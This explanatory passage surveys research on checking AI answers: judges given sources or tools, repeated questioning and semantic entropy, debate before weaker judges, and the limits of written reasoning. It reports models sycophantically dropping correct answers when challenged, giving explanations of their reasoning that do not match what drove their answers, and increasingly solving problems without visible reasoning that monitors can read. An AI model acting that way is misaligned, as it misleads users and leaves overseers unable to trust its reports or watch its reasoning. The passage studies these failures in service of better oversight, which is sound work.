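A checker can also have evidence that the first system lacked, or that an ordinary AI judge never sees. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain the cost. An AI judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

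Across a larger collection of such cases, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Having the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In a related test, the most relevant 11% of the source was almost as useful as all of it.

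A judge without the necessary material can also make answers worse. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model's answers first met 84% of the user's requirements, but only 70% after the model revised them in response to a judge that had not seen the requirements. When the researchers told the model to revise without any feedback, the answers met 87%.

Tools help in a similar way. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to check written commentary on chess games. A commentary might say that a queen attacks a bishop when a pawn blocks its path, an error that a simple program can detect with certainty. In one example, an existing AI judge gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims were false. The new judge, which had to check claims with chess programs, correctly identified only one as true. Tools also helped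 the models that wrote the commentary. When GPT-5.4 could use them, its error rate on checkable statements fell from 22.0% to 9.2%. The tools could not determine whether a commentary explained the important ideas in a position.

An incomplete source can mislead a checker. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked AI judges whether answers relied on technical standards that newer ones had replaced. With a correct list of replacements, the judges caught nearly every outdated standard. The researchers then removed 24 replacements from the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught one of those 24 with the incomplete list and 23 with only the texts of the standards. GPT-5.5 caught 9 with the list and 23 without it. The judges mostly treated a missing entry as evidence that the standard was still in force, much as radiologists overlooked cancers that an AI system had failed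 to mark.

### Asking the question again

A lawyer may ask a witness the same question twice, in different words, to see whether the answers match. A program can question an AI system this way dozens of times, starting a new session each time so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. It then groups the answers by meaning, so that "1871" and "in 1871" count as the same answer, and measures how much they vary.

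One measure of spread is semantic entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers with each meaning. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly among five meanings, it is about 2.3. You can calculate it without knowing the right answer, and a high value suggests that the model is producing a plausible answer without having the information. But *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that comparing repeated answers misses errors that a model makes every time.

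Errors that a model repeats across attempts are common. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites tests of how well semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, separates wrong answers from right ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.88 on errors that varied between attempts and 0.46 on errors that did not. The same paper cites a finding by Ding (2026) that GPT-4.1 was wrong in 48% of the cases where it gave the same answer to a difficult science question more than 80% of the time. Consistency showed only that the model had a settled answer, which might have come from a widespread misconception in its training data.

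Rewording a question can expose some errors that repeating it misses. When Ding also shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29%. The model's repeated answers had often matched because of an option's position rather than its content. Rewording won't expose a misconception that doesn't depend on wording, so a consistent answer still needs to be checked against something outside the model.

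### Why a retreat under pressure says little

When a human expert concedes a point under cross-examination, the concession is informative because the expert has a reputation to protect and a client who wanted a different answer. A language model has neither, and its training may even encourage it to give way, because the people who rate models' answers tend to prefer agreement. Researchers call this tendency to give way sycophancy.

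*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4–11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", a question that contains no information about the subject. They changed 15–34% when the user insisted on something false.

A model's retreat under challenge is useful evidence of an error only if models give way mainly when they are wrong. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that, under pressure, the two models replaced a right answer with a wrong one 42–43% of the time, but replaced a wrong answer with the right one only 12–14% of the time. If such a model had answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, a user who challenged every answer would lose about 34 correct answers and gain two or three.

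Larger models vary more in how they respond to challenges. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven leading models, comparing each exchange that included a challenge with an otherwise identical one that didn't. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. The models that gave way most to a bare challenge were often not those that gave way most when the user asserted the opposite answer. A user therefore cannot tell what a changed answer means without knowing how that model responds to that kind of challenge.

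A good expert should change an answer when somebody produces new evidence, so training a model never to back down would not solve the problem. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures how often a model gives up a right answer when the user offers nothing new and how often it corrects a wrong one after seeing relevant evidence. When questioning an answer, it helps to give evidence the model can check, such as "Passage 1 gives a price range", rather than "I think you're wrong", which shows only what the user wants to hear.

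### Debate in front of a weaker judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that each debater should be able to focus on a specific flaw in the other's argument until the dispute is simple enough for a person to judge. Someone who knew no toxicology could have judged the black plastics paper this way. One debater would argue that the estimated intake is close to the reference dose, the other would reply that the reference dose is 60 × 7,000, and the judge would only have to multiply.

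Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Some of the gain came from the debaters quoting the hidden text. The advantage shrank or disappeared in later experiments that let the judge see all the evidence.

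People have also judged debates about facts outside their expertise. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debates raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific developments, with three short turns each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant improvement but still only modestly better than a coin toss. They started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3% accuracy.

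A single AI adviser, assigned to argue for the right answer half the time, did not improve people's accuracy. A more capable adviser may reduce accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and were less accurate as a result.

AI judges benefited less consistently from reading the debates than people did. When the judges were not assigned a belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. Letting several similar AI judges discuss the case did not help. Outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one.

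### When the truthful side has an advantage

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict when a critic helps a judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five model combinations they tried. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections as testimony without testing them.

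Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. By contrast, mock jurors who heard an opposing expert became more sceptical of both sound and flawed research. The critic probably did better because it gave the judge something to test, such as an input that made the program fail. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique would have worked as well with less computation. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

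The truthful side can win reliably only if the dispute comes down to a point that the judge can and does check, and only if the truthful debater can find the flaw in the opposing argument. Two copies of one model have learned from the same data, and if both lack the fact that would expose a mistake, neither can raise it. An argument can also be so long or tangled that nobody can locate the faulty step, a problem that theorists are trying to remove by changing the rules of debate. Finally, each point may be true while the selection is misleading. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a judge can verify the right statement and still draw a conclusion that a debater has steered them towards.

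### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These steps can influence the answer because a model generates each word from the text so far. But much of the computation never appears as text, and the written steps may leave out something that affected the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

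An explanation that a user requests afterwards is even weaker evidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own mistakes could be inconsistent with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions. A model may sensibly explain what misled it, then make the same mistake just as confidently when asked again.

Written reasoning is still useful as an argument, because a reader can check its calculations and sources whether or not the model relied on them. To find out what the model relied on, the reader needs to rerun it with some of the input changed, as an opponent could do to challenge AI evidence in court. For example, if an intelligence report written by an AI attributes its conclusion mainly to satellite images, a reviewer can remove the images and request the report several more times. If the conclusion and the stated confidence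 stay the same, they probably did not depend on the images.
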